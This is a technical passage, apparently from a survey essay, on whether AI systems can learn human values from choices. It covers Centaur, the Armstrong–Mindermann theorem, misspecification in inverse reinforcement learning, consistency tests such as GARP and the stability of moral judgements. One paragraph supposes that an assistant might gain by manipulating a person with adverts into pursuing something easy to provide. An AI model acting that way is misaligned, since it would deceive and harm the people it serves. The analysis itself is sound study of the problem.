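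Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64% to the actual choices of people left out of training, compared with 56% for the unmodified Llama and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Centaur also predicted choices well in experiments unlike those in its training data, including one on moral decisions. Smaller models and models without the extra training were less consistent in these experiments.

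Some of this accuracy may come from shallow patterns. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. A person would have answered J, but Centaur kept predicting the choices of people who had received the original instructions, and still did better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of past choices, Centaur beat those models on two tasks. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices in regular ways, and a model can use those patterns to predict choices without representing what people want. But Centaur was more accurate with the original text, so it made some use of the content.

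Other critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts well but questions what this implies about human cognition. A value learner doesn't need a model with human-like memory or reaction times, so these objections matter less here than Liu and Ding's. If a model predicts choices from surface patterns, its accuracy on familiar questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. One example is the small language model that missed Schröder and colleagues' slight rewordings of moral scenarios.

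There is less evidence about people whose values are unusual. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data lean strongly towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, and that the data mostly lack information about individuals, such as age, personality or social position. The model's average accuracy on such data can be high even if it is wrong about nearly everyone in a small group.

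Coverage and closeness have very different consequences for such a group. Suppose 95% of people want formal letters, Maria is among the 5% who want chatty ones, and the reference model writes each kind in those proportions. With ε = 0.01, someone in the majority needs 5 drafts and Maria needs 93, which mainly takes more computing time. But reweighting the model so that 90% of its letters are chatty requires an η of about 5.1, which raises the factor e^η in Wu and colleagues' bound to 171. For Maria, the reference model comfortably satisfies coverage but isn't close to right. If training then makes the majority's letters still more common, as in Huang and colleagues' example of collapse, she may lose coverage as well.

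## Can a person's mistakes be told apart from their values?

Maria starts a job application a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She may have wanted the job and underestimated the work, as people often do, or she may not have wanted it at all. She may also enjoy writing late at night, in which case an assistant could please her by deleting the draft so she can rewrite it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar story about a graduate student, which also includes a deleted draft, to illustrate what a system might do if it assumes the wrong kind of mistake.

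The assumptions considered so far mostly limit what Maria's values could be. But her behaviour also depends on her planner, the process that turns her values into actions, including any errors and biases. The Bradley–Terry model is a simple planner in which mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in reward grows. Underestimating the work, however, is a systematic error, so it won't average out over more applications.

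### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an assistant can infer if it assumes nothing about the planner. They suppose it already knows Maria's policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation, so it has no unseen answers left to predict and the coin-flip argument doesn't apply. The assistant only has to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

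"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. For example, if Maria takes jobs close to home, she may like short commutes and choose well, or she may like long ones and choose badly every time.

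Restricting the hypothesis class doesn't solve this by itself. Whether the class contains two value systems or a million, they all fit everything Maria does. Watching her in more tasks doesn't help either, because a single planner that ignores the reward function can fit her behaviour in all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum. Suppose there are two jobs with rewards between −1 and 1, so the maximum regret, the reward lost by not picking the better job, is 2. If the assistant picks job A with probability q, it loses 2(1 − q) on average when A is worth 1 and B is worth −1, and 2q when the rewards are reversed. These losses add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Tossing a coin makes both losses exactly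 1. Without an assumption about the planner, complete knowledge of Maria's behaviour therefore gives no better guarantee than a coin toss.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

It seems contrived to suppose that Maria hates everything she chooses, so we might tell the assistant to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the description length of the planner and reward function together. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

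- Maria wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each absurd explanation consists of a description of her behaviour and a few extra instructions. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces her behaviour. If the shortest program for her behaviour has a million bits and the extra instructions take 100, the absurd explanations have at most 1,000,100 bits, and no correct explanation has fewer than 999,900.

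In a fourth, more dangerous explanation, the sign of every reward in Maria's true reward function is reversed, and her true planner is modified to reverse it back before planning. This explanation predicts the same behaviour and is hardly longer than the true one, but an assistant that adopted the reversed values would work against everything she wants. All four explanations predict her answers perfectly, so the Occam bound on prediction error still holds, but it doesn't limit how wrong the assistant can be about what she wants.

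| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy | Proved |
| Some reward function gives at least half the maximum regret | Proved |
| The three absurd explanations fit her behaviour | Proved |
| They are within c bits of the shortest explanation | Proved for "c-reasonable" programming languages |
| The reversed explanation is within c bits of the true one | Proved for "c-reasonable" programming languages |
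| An explanation people would accept is much longer than the absurd ones | Argued, but not proved |

A language is c-reasonable if simple operations, such as reversing a sign twice or running a planner on a reward function, add at most c bits. A language invented to state the true explanation in one bit fails this test. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on intuition for how small c should be, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

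Even a small c can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the double reversal adds ten bits, the reversed explanation is about a thousand times less probable than the true one. But the theorem doesn't determine which of the two is shorter, and a language with a shorter command for minimising than for maximising could make the reversed one shorter.

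The argument for the last row is that an acceptable explanation must state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include such details. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so choosing an explanation adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. The claim is plausible, but proving it would require formally defining an acceptable explanation, which would come close to solving the original problem. If the claim is false, the true explanation would still only tie with the absurd ones.

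Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Taking running time into account doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward function, since that planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally long would exclude all three absurd explanations, but a designer could meet this requirement by combining two of them, each covering some of the situations.

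The ambiguity becomes more serious if the assistant can influence Maria. If it shows her manipulative adverts and she buys the product, her purchase could mean either that she wants it or that the adverts overrode her judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant that gives even a small probability to the first explanation may expect to gain by manipulating her into pursuing something easy to provide.

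### What remains unknown once the planner is fixed

The usual solution is to assume a particular planner. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study a planner that extends Bradley–Terry to decisions with later consequences. The probability that the person picks an action grows exponentially with the action's total value, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. They assume that the learner knows this rule, the amount of noise in the person's choices, the discount factor and how actions change the situation.

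The reward function is still not fully determined. With 10 situations and three actions in each, there are 30 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the three actions add up to 1, so each situation provides only two independent numbers, or 20 in all. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, and Cao and colleagues prove that they correspond to the values of the 10 situations. Exactly one reward function fits the behaviour for each choice of those values.

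We therefore can't tell from behaviour in one environment whether a person likes something or likes what it leads to. Suppose Maria goes to an interview 73% of the time instead of staying at home, which means the total value of going is 1 higher than that of staying. She may enjoy interviews, with an immediate reward of 1, or dislike them, with an immediate reward of −1 and a benefit of 2 from the chance of a job. If interviews became half as likely to lead to jobs, she would still go 73% of the time in the first case but only 50% in the second.

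Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant if they differ in a way that separates the values of situations. One environment can be enough if it ends at a known time with a known final reward and her actions have varied enough effects, because the future matters less to her as the end approaches. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds finite-sample guarantees for a learner that selects one reward function to represent all those that fit.

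### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Any model of a human planner will contain errors, but some models can tolerate them. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that Boltzmann rationality tolerates a fair amount of error. This model is closely related to Cao and colleagues' planner, but it assumes that the person expects to act optimally after the current choice. If the designer uses it and Maria picks the best action more often than any other in every situation, the learned reward function has the same optimal plans as her true one, however her mistakes are distributed among the other actions. If the designer instead assumes that she never makes mistakes, this guarantee is lost under any departure from that assumption.

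The guarantee doesn't cover second-best options. Suppose three jobs are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to Maria, but the second has an off-putting title, so she picks them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The assistant correctly learns that the first job is best, but if that job is no longer available, it will recommend the worst one. If the best job had the off-putting title instead, the guarantee wouldn't have applied.

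Misjudging how noisy Maria is does no harm here, since it only rescales the learned rewards. But even a small error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can do harm. Skalse and Abate proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), though in the 2022 paper they had presumed that nearly correct assumptions about these would lead to nearly correct plans. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all plans alike, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, the learned reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one.

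For example, suppose that Maria cares only about money, that 1,000 euros is worth one unit of reward to her, and that her true discount factor is 0.99 a month. A loan of 99,500 euros now, with 100,000 to repay next month, is worth 99.5 − 99 = 0.5 to her, and she accepts such loans 62% of the time. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 calculates a value of 1.5 and predicts that she will accept 82% of the time. It can explain the difference by concluding that being in debt bothers her as much as losing 1,000 euros. If a designer then corrects the discount factor but keeps the learned reward function, the assistant will value the loan at −0.5 and turn it down. With larger loans, a smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

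Restricting the values the assistant considers would help here. If the hypothesis class contained only reward functions that depend on money, the assistant couldn't have invented a dislike of debt and would have had to look for the error in its planner. Skalse and Abate note that a smaller class can remove the worst cases, as long as it still contains the true reward function.

They also prove that, for any planner that responds continuously to rewards, small errors in the observed policy can completely reverse the learned ranking. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem relies on people who are almost indifferent, such as someone who picks one of two jobs 50.1% of the time. An error of 0.2 percentage points reverses the inferred preference, and the distance measure counts that as the maximum error, although little is at stake in a near-tie. All these theorems concern the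 worst-case reward function, so they don't establish how common large errors are.

### When the right order is enough

A reward model used only to pick the best of several responses doesn't need the Bradley–Terry form. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. Any such model picks as well as the true reward function would, even if it badly predicts how often people choose one response over another.

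The Bradley–Terry model can be derived by assuming that each annotator is consistent but biased, and that the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses has a logistic distribution centred on zero. A normal distribution gives a slightly different formula, the Thurstone model. Learning only the order of the rewards requires a much weaker assumption, that people are more likely to be right than wrong and become more reliable as the difference in reward grows. The most accurate predictor of their choices then ranks every pair correctly. A designer can even train an ordinary classifier to predict, from each response alone, whether it will win its comparison, and use the classifier's score as the reward.

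The formal guarantee ensures the right order in about 91% of pairs only if annotators are right about 99.5% of the time on nearly all pairs and the model agrees with 99.95% of their choices.

Knowing the order of outcomes isn't enough when the system has to choose between a chance of a good outcome and a guaranteed middling one, or when training balances the reward against a penalty for departing from a reference model. The learned order is also wrong wherever most people share a bias. If 60% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, collecting more annotations only makes the reward model more likely to rank the wrong answer higher.

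### Learning how a person errs

Instead of assuming a planner, a designer can try to learn one from tasks in which the person's goal is known. If we know that Maria is trying to win at chess, we can learn something about how she plans from her losing moves. The assistant can then use that knowledge to interpret her choices when it doesn't know her goal.

Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people who moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave too much weight to immediate rewards, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version, making 12 in all. One method trained a neural network to imitate a simulated person's planning on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. A second method, which used no known rewards, first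 trained the network to plan optimally and then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the behaviour. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a system earned by planning with the inferred rewards.

| Treatment of the planner | All 12 types | Optimal person | Optimal person with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assumed noisily optimal | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
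| Learned from known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The network without a starting point predicted the optimal person's actions in new grids more accurately than the version that started from optimal planning (72% against 64%). But the rewards it inferred were almost useless, so a designer who judged the two by their predictions would have picked the wrong one.

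Learning the planner with a neural network also lowered performance. With an exact optimal planner instead, the system earned 98.1% of the maximum for the optimal person, so the network's approximations lost more than the learned biases usually gained. Better networks could reduce that loss, but the assumption that people plan the same way across tasks will be harder to justify. Maria may play chess carefully and still underestimate every application she writes. Somebody must also know her goals in the training tasks, which is easy in chess but not when she is choosing a career.

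### Assumptions that people share

People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observing behaviour. These assumptions concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which goals are likely. One example is that people usually come close to achieving their goals. This rules out the reversed explanation, under which Maria would fail at everything she tried to do.

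Asking Maria what she wanted still requires such assumptions. Her policy includes her answers, so a planner that explains all her actions can also explain why she says she wanted the job. We treat a sincere statement as better evidence of her goals than a missed deadline, which is itself a normative assumption. It seems sensible, but the designer has to supply it.

Another proposal is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are very strong, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and sends the money to the winner. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. An observer who could see whether her calculation used the cards or Bob's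 behaviour could tell these opposite goals apart, even though both lead her to call. With a real brain, the observer would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that again requires assumptions.

Shared assumptions may not lead to a single answer. Psychologists have found that people disagree about which choices are rational in well-known puzzles, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. An assistant may therefore need to know whose standard of rationality to apply, and Maria's own standard may shift with how the question is phrased.

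### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

Once we know the form of someone's mistakes, the mistakes can help us learn their values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with a larger reward on one side and a smaller one on the other. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference.

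Uncertainty can be just as useful when the person makes no mistakes. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider yes-or-no decisions that turn out to be right or wrong. A government's decision whether to quarantine a traveller with symptoms and no test reveals something about how it weighs freedom against public health. Its decision not to quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test reveals nothing about this, because any government would decide the same way.

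Suppose Maria must decide whether to join various start-ups, each with a probability q of surviving. Let c be her loss from joining one that fails, and 1 − c her loss from passing up one that survives. Her expected loss is c(1 − q) if she joins and (1 − c)q if she passes, so she should join whenever q is at least c. If she joins start-ups with at least a 30% chance of survival, then passing up one that survives is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad for her as joining one that fails.

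The assistant has to find this threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that it can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

ln(2/δ) / (p ε)

decisions, where p measures how often she faces probabilities close to c. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough for ε and δ at 5%. If Maria always knows which firms will survive, she joins those and no others, whatever c is. No number of decisions can then reveal it.

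The method also works for some people who decide badly. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of an emergency doctor who considers only a patient's blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best possible use of them. If the assistant knows which information the doctor uses, it can learn c from about as many decisions as it would need from a doctor who decides perfectly. If it doesn't know, it can still learn c under a further smoothness condition, but the number of decisions it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Assuming only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal isn't enough, because several values of c may then fit even unlimited data.

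All these guarantees require the assistant to know the true probabilities, and the person to judge them correctly from the information they use. Suppose Maria is an optimist who doubles every start-up's chance of survival. She still joins whenever she believes the chance is at least 30%, so she joins whenever the true chance is at least 15%. The assistant concludes that missing a success is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 times, as bad for her as joining a failure. Someone who judged the chances correctly but was keener on start-ups would make the same decisions, so watching Maria make more decisions can't correct the error. Asking her what she thinks each firm's chances are would correct it, provided she reports the beliefs she acts on.

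## Are people's choices and moral judgements stable and consistent?

On Monday the assistant asks Maria whether she would accept an extra hour of commuting for 300 euros a month, and she says yes. On Thursday it asks again, and she says no. Under every assumption so far, her answers come from one fixed set of values, but no ranking that puts one option above the other fits both answers. A learner can't tell from these two answers alone whether one was a slip, she likes the options equally, she has no settled view, or her values changed during the week. A guarantee can still hold in the first two cases, but it is harder to maintain in the last two.

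### A test for contradictory choices

Economists can test consistency without asking the same question twice, by checking whether a person's purchases at different prices contradict one another. Suppose coffee costs 2 euros and cake 1 euro, and Maria spends 12 euros on five coffees and two cakes. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends 12 euros on two coffees and five cakes. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only 9 euros, leaving her 3 euros for more of something she likes. Her first purchase implies that she prefers the first basket, and her second implies the opposite.

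The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such contradictions. When Maria buys a basket, she reveals that she likes it at least as much as any other she could have afforded. If her purchases reveal, directly or through a chain of other baskets, that she likes basket A at least as much as basket B, GARP requires that she never buy B when A is cheaper. By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that rises with every good fits them all.

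Few people pass perfectly, so economists also measure how badly someone fails. The critical cost efficiency index is the largest fraction of her budgets that Maria can keep without her choices contradicting each other. In the example, the contradiction disappears once we shrink both budgets from 12 euros to 9, so her index is 9/12, or 0.75. We can interpret this as her wasting up to a quarter of her money. An index of 1 means consistency, apart from borderline cases. If she had bought four of each in the first week, that basket would have cost exactly 12 euros in the second week, and her purchases would violate GARP with an index of 1. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that any index that detects every such case must jump when purchases change by a tiny amount.

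### The laboratory and the supermarket

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used this index to measure the quality of people's decisions. The 1,182 participants came from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, they divided points between two accounts, with the exchange rate between the accounts changing from round to round. They knew that only one account, chosen at random, would pay out.

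The average index was 0.881. About 23% of participants never contradicted themselves, and 45% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for calling someone a utility maximiser. To check that the test wasn't so weak that anyone would pass, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random. The simulated people averaged 0.659, and every one of them violated GARP.

However, even poor choices can be consistent. A participant who always puts every point in the blue account gets a perfect consistency score of 1, even in rounds where blue gives fewer points than red and both are equally likely to pay. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, which should make no difference to anyone who cares only about the money. The average score then fell to 0.733. So a utility function can fit someone's choices well and still describe poorly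 what they want.

They also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. They concluded that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions in many areas of life. If so, a designer could give Maria a short test to learn how far to trust her choices of jobs.

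*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. The customers made 22 choices much like those in the Dutch experiment, and the study compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average index was almost the same in both settings, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the two settings were almost uncorrelated.

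Despite the similar averages, the experiment and the supermarket gave different results on a stricter test. The researchers shuffled each person's own spending shares among the budgets that person faced, and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In the experiment 77% of people passed, but only 23% did in the supermarket. One possible reason is that when someone spends about the same share on meat every month, the shuffled choices score well too, whether or not prices influence the real ones.

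Measurement error may explain some of the missing correlation, since nobody observes a shopper's real budget for meat and vegetables. But scores also correlated weakly within the supermarket, at no more than 0.19 across types of food or years. Among 302 other customers who did three laboratory tasks (about risk, sharing money and buying food), the correlations were between 0.25 and 0.41. On this evidence, consistency depends on the setting as well as the person, and a test with coloured accounts is a poor guide to how consistently Maria chooses jobs.

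Some contradictions in the supermarket came from changes in circumstances. People's tastes shifted towards vegetables in spring compared with autumn and winter, and their tastes at meal times differed from those at other hours. A learner that records the season can treat "vegetables in April" and "vegetables in November" as different goods, which removes the contradiction. The learning target is then fixed again, but the learner needs more data because it has more preferences to learn.

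Ties explain other contradictions. Most experiments force people to pick one option, so someone who likes two equally will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. For 72% of them, a ranking that could include ties fitted at least 35 of the 50 choices, whereas no such ranking fitted more than 25 choices for any simulated random chooser. Of these people, 83% had at least one tie, and on average they had more than three among the 15 possible pairs.

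### True cycles or changing rankings

Repeated choices can look circular even when a person has a clear ranking at every moment. Suppose Maria still ranks three jobs A, B, C on pay, C, A, B on commute, and B, C, A on colleagues, but instead of choosing by majority, she thinks about only one criterion on any given day, each equally often. She picks A over B on two days out of three, B over C on two days out of three, and C over A on two days out of three. Her usual choices form a cycle, although she never held a circular preference on any day. (Pooling the choices of different people can create the same illusion.)

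Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that much of the famous evidence against transitivity confuses these two things. They propose a test that allows rankings to change from one choice to the next. If Maria always has some ranking without ties, transitivity requires the frequencies of her choices to satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

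The changeable Maria just passes, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, the maximum allowed. If a mixture of rankings explains someone's choices, and they pick A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, they must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If they pick A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain their choices, even though they usually prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C.

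Amos Tversky's 1969 study became the standard evidence of circular preferences. It reported data from eight people, whom he had selected from 18 because they seemed prone to such cycles. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data, only one of the eight violated the inequalities by more than chance could explain. They then ran their own experiment with 18 unselected people, who each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets of five. Two of the 54 resulting data sets showed significant violations, both from the same person, while chance alone would produce up to about three. The test was reasonably powerful, since it rejected 77% of simulated data sets drawn from randomly chosen alternatives.

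Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes the assumption that people draw a fresh ranking for every choice. The inequalities also can't detect some circular preferences. If Maria preferred A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and had the reverse cycle the other half, she would pick each job in every pair 50% of the time and easily satisfy them. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of circular preferences might fit their data too, but consider their own explanation simpler.

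Other researchers still find circular choices. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and fitted a model in which people compare gambles one dimension at a time. Many individuals' usual choices formed cycles that the model predicted. This counts against the cycles being pure noise, but a ranking that changes over time can also make someone's usual choices circular. *Risky decision making* reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern of circular choices failed. The evidence therefore supports transitivity at any one moment better than it supports a stable ranking.

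An assistant that always predicts the changeable Maria's usual choice among those three jobs is wrong a third of the time, and no single ranking fits even its predictions. If the assistant can see which criterion she is using, it can instead learn three separate rankings, one for each criterion, and so have a fixed target again. For 50 jobs, this modestly increases the VC dimension, from 49 to 147.

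### Who should get the kidney

Moral judgements might be more stable than tastes in gambles or groceries, because people often regard them as matters of principle. In the wartime dilemmas described earlier, participants' compromises between soldiers' and civilians' lives satisfied GARP. But the participants answered in a single session, so the results don't show whether they would make the same choices a week later.

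In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependants and their time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients or their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

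In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 12–14% of the time on three controversial pairs. Two answers from the same person conflict more often than this, because either answer can be the unusual one. Someone with a 14% rate will give different answers on two separate occasions 24% of the time.

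Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that answers varied most when the two patients had similar weighted totals. A learner can't simply avoid these close questions, because they are also the ones that reveal most about a person's trade-offs. Hurry doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones.

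The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions. Models trained on two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. These figures are not a fair measure of how much more people resemble themselves than others, because the models of different people used the answers from all their sessions, which makes them less erratic. A fairer benchmark is an imaginary participant who follows one rule perfectly. Models trained on single sessions of that participant agreed 89% of the time, so about half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would have occurred even if the person were completely stable.

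Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Changes were again more common for close calls, and also among people whose answers depended on many features of the patients rather than one or two.

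These changes affect how well a model can predict a person's answers. Keswani and colleagues divided participants by whether their repeated answers were stable and whether the models fitted to their separate sessions agreed. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, though its error rate was higher than that of the single-person models for every group.

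Part of the larger gap is unavoidable and may be harmless. If Maria gives her usual answer 80% of the time, a model that knows it perfectly will still mispredict about a fifth of her answers. Disagreement between session models is ambiguous too, because erratic answers make the fitted weights vary even if the person's values stay the same. The evidence for real change is that, for the most unstable group, a model trained on one session made more errors as time passed in three of four comparisons. Noise alone would have kept the error rate constant. Across all participants, session models also agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12).

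These experiments lasted at most about two weeks, and the decisions about kidneys were hypothetical. Doctors who actually make such decisions might be more consistent, and people might change far more over a year.

Economists can also apply GARP to moral survey questions. The method in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) limits which combinations of answers a respondent may give. For example, agreeing more strongly that it is acceptable to hide a painful truth might require agreeing less strongly that society may restrict individual freedom. Varying these limits works like varying prices. Seror gave each of 39 language models 161 such choices about five moral questions. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated respondents who chose at random; about two would be expected to reach that level by luck. Each choice offered only a random sample of the permitted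 answers, so even a consistent respondent could fail the test. Still, the result gives designers reason for caution about using a language model as a stand-in for a person with stable moral views.

### No settled answer to find

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that people often construct preferences when someone asks, instead of looking up an answer they already have. On this view, Maria had no fixed price for an hour of commuting before the assistant mentioned 300 euros. The way it asks, the order of its questions and the numbers it mentions all help shape her answer, just as people's social security numbers affected what they would pay in the earlier example. Once those people had a starting point, they responded consistently and sensibly to differences in quantity and quality, so a learner could fit their answers well and still mistake the starting point for a value.

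People can also find out what they care about by constructing their preferences. In the Chinese experiment, people's choices were more consistent in the second half than in the first. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the most stable participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been working out a principle, which would make their later answers the better guide to their values, or they may have been tired and taken a short cut, which would make the earlier answers better.

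A different explanation is that preferences are incomplete. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that some human values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be compared on a common scale. If Maria can't compare the dull job near her parents with the exciting one abroad but has to choose, her answer may change from one day to the next.

Incomparability and indifference both make people's answers change, but a designer can tell them apart by slightly improving one option. If Maria is indifferent between the two jobs, adding 20 euros a month to the dull job should be enough to make her choose it. If she can't compare them, it shouldn't be enough, even though she would certainly prefer the dull job with the extra money to the same job without it. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this pattern of incomparability. Under that model, if she picks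 each job half the time, any raise that makes her reliably choose the better-paid dull job over the original must also make her reliably choose it over the exciting job. The kidney experiments didn't include this check, so we can't tell how many of their close calls were ties and how many were comparisons that people couldn't make.

### What noise costs

The usual reply is that people have a stable core of values and that the noise around it averages out. The kidney data fit this well for clear cases. For close calls, the designer can again ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If Maria gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of five answers matches it about 98% of the time, provided they come from different weeks, so that one bad mood can't affect them all.

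Repeating questions isn't necessary for a guarantee. Suppose her values are on a list of N candidates, and on every question she slips with probability η, independently and less than half the time. The assistant picks the candidate that conflicts with the fewest answers. A wrong candidate can do as well as the true one only if, among the questions on which the two disagree, at least half of her answers are slips. For k such questions, the chance of that is at most (2√(η(1 − η)))^k. A bad candidate disagrees with the true one on at least a fraction ε of questions, so by the same argument as for answers without slips, it is enough that

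m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

When there are no slips, this formula is the same as the earlier one for finite lists. The table shows how much slips add for a million candidates, with ε at 1% and δ at 5%.

| Answers that are slips | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,680 |
| 6% | 3,200 |
| 20% | 8,400 |
| 40% | 83,200 |

At the rates in the kidney experiments, noise therefore multiplies the requirement by between two and five. Losing realizability increased it much more, to about 87,500, and gave a weaker guarantee. The increase from noise becomes severe only as answers become nearly random.

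Real slips, however, are rare in clear cases and common in close calls. If Maria gives her usual answer to a question only 60% of the time, an assistant needs about 65 independent answers to identify it with 95% confidence. If the question is about her own job, she loses little when the assistant gets it wrong. Boerstler and colleagues object that this reasoning doesn't apply to kidney allocation, because a person who is nearly indifferent between two patients is deciding which of them gets the transplant, and that decision matters greatly to the patients.

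### Why drift is worse

If Maria's values change, an assistant that averages all her answers equally will grow more confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose the pay rise she wants for an extra hour of commuting climbs steadily from 200 euros to 400 over two years. The assistant's estimate will settle near 300, which is too low now and was too high at the start.

It can discard old answers, but then it has fewer to learn from. Imagine that between one answer and the next, her values change on a fraction Δ of questions. If the assistant uses only the last m answers and the class has VC dimension d, then, ignoring constants, it errs on about d/m of questions for lack of data and on up to mΔ because the data are out of date. The sum is smallest when m is √(d/Δ), and it is then

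2√(dΔ).

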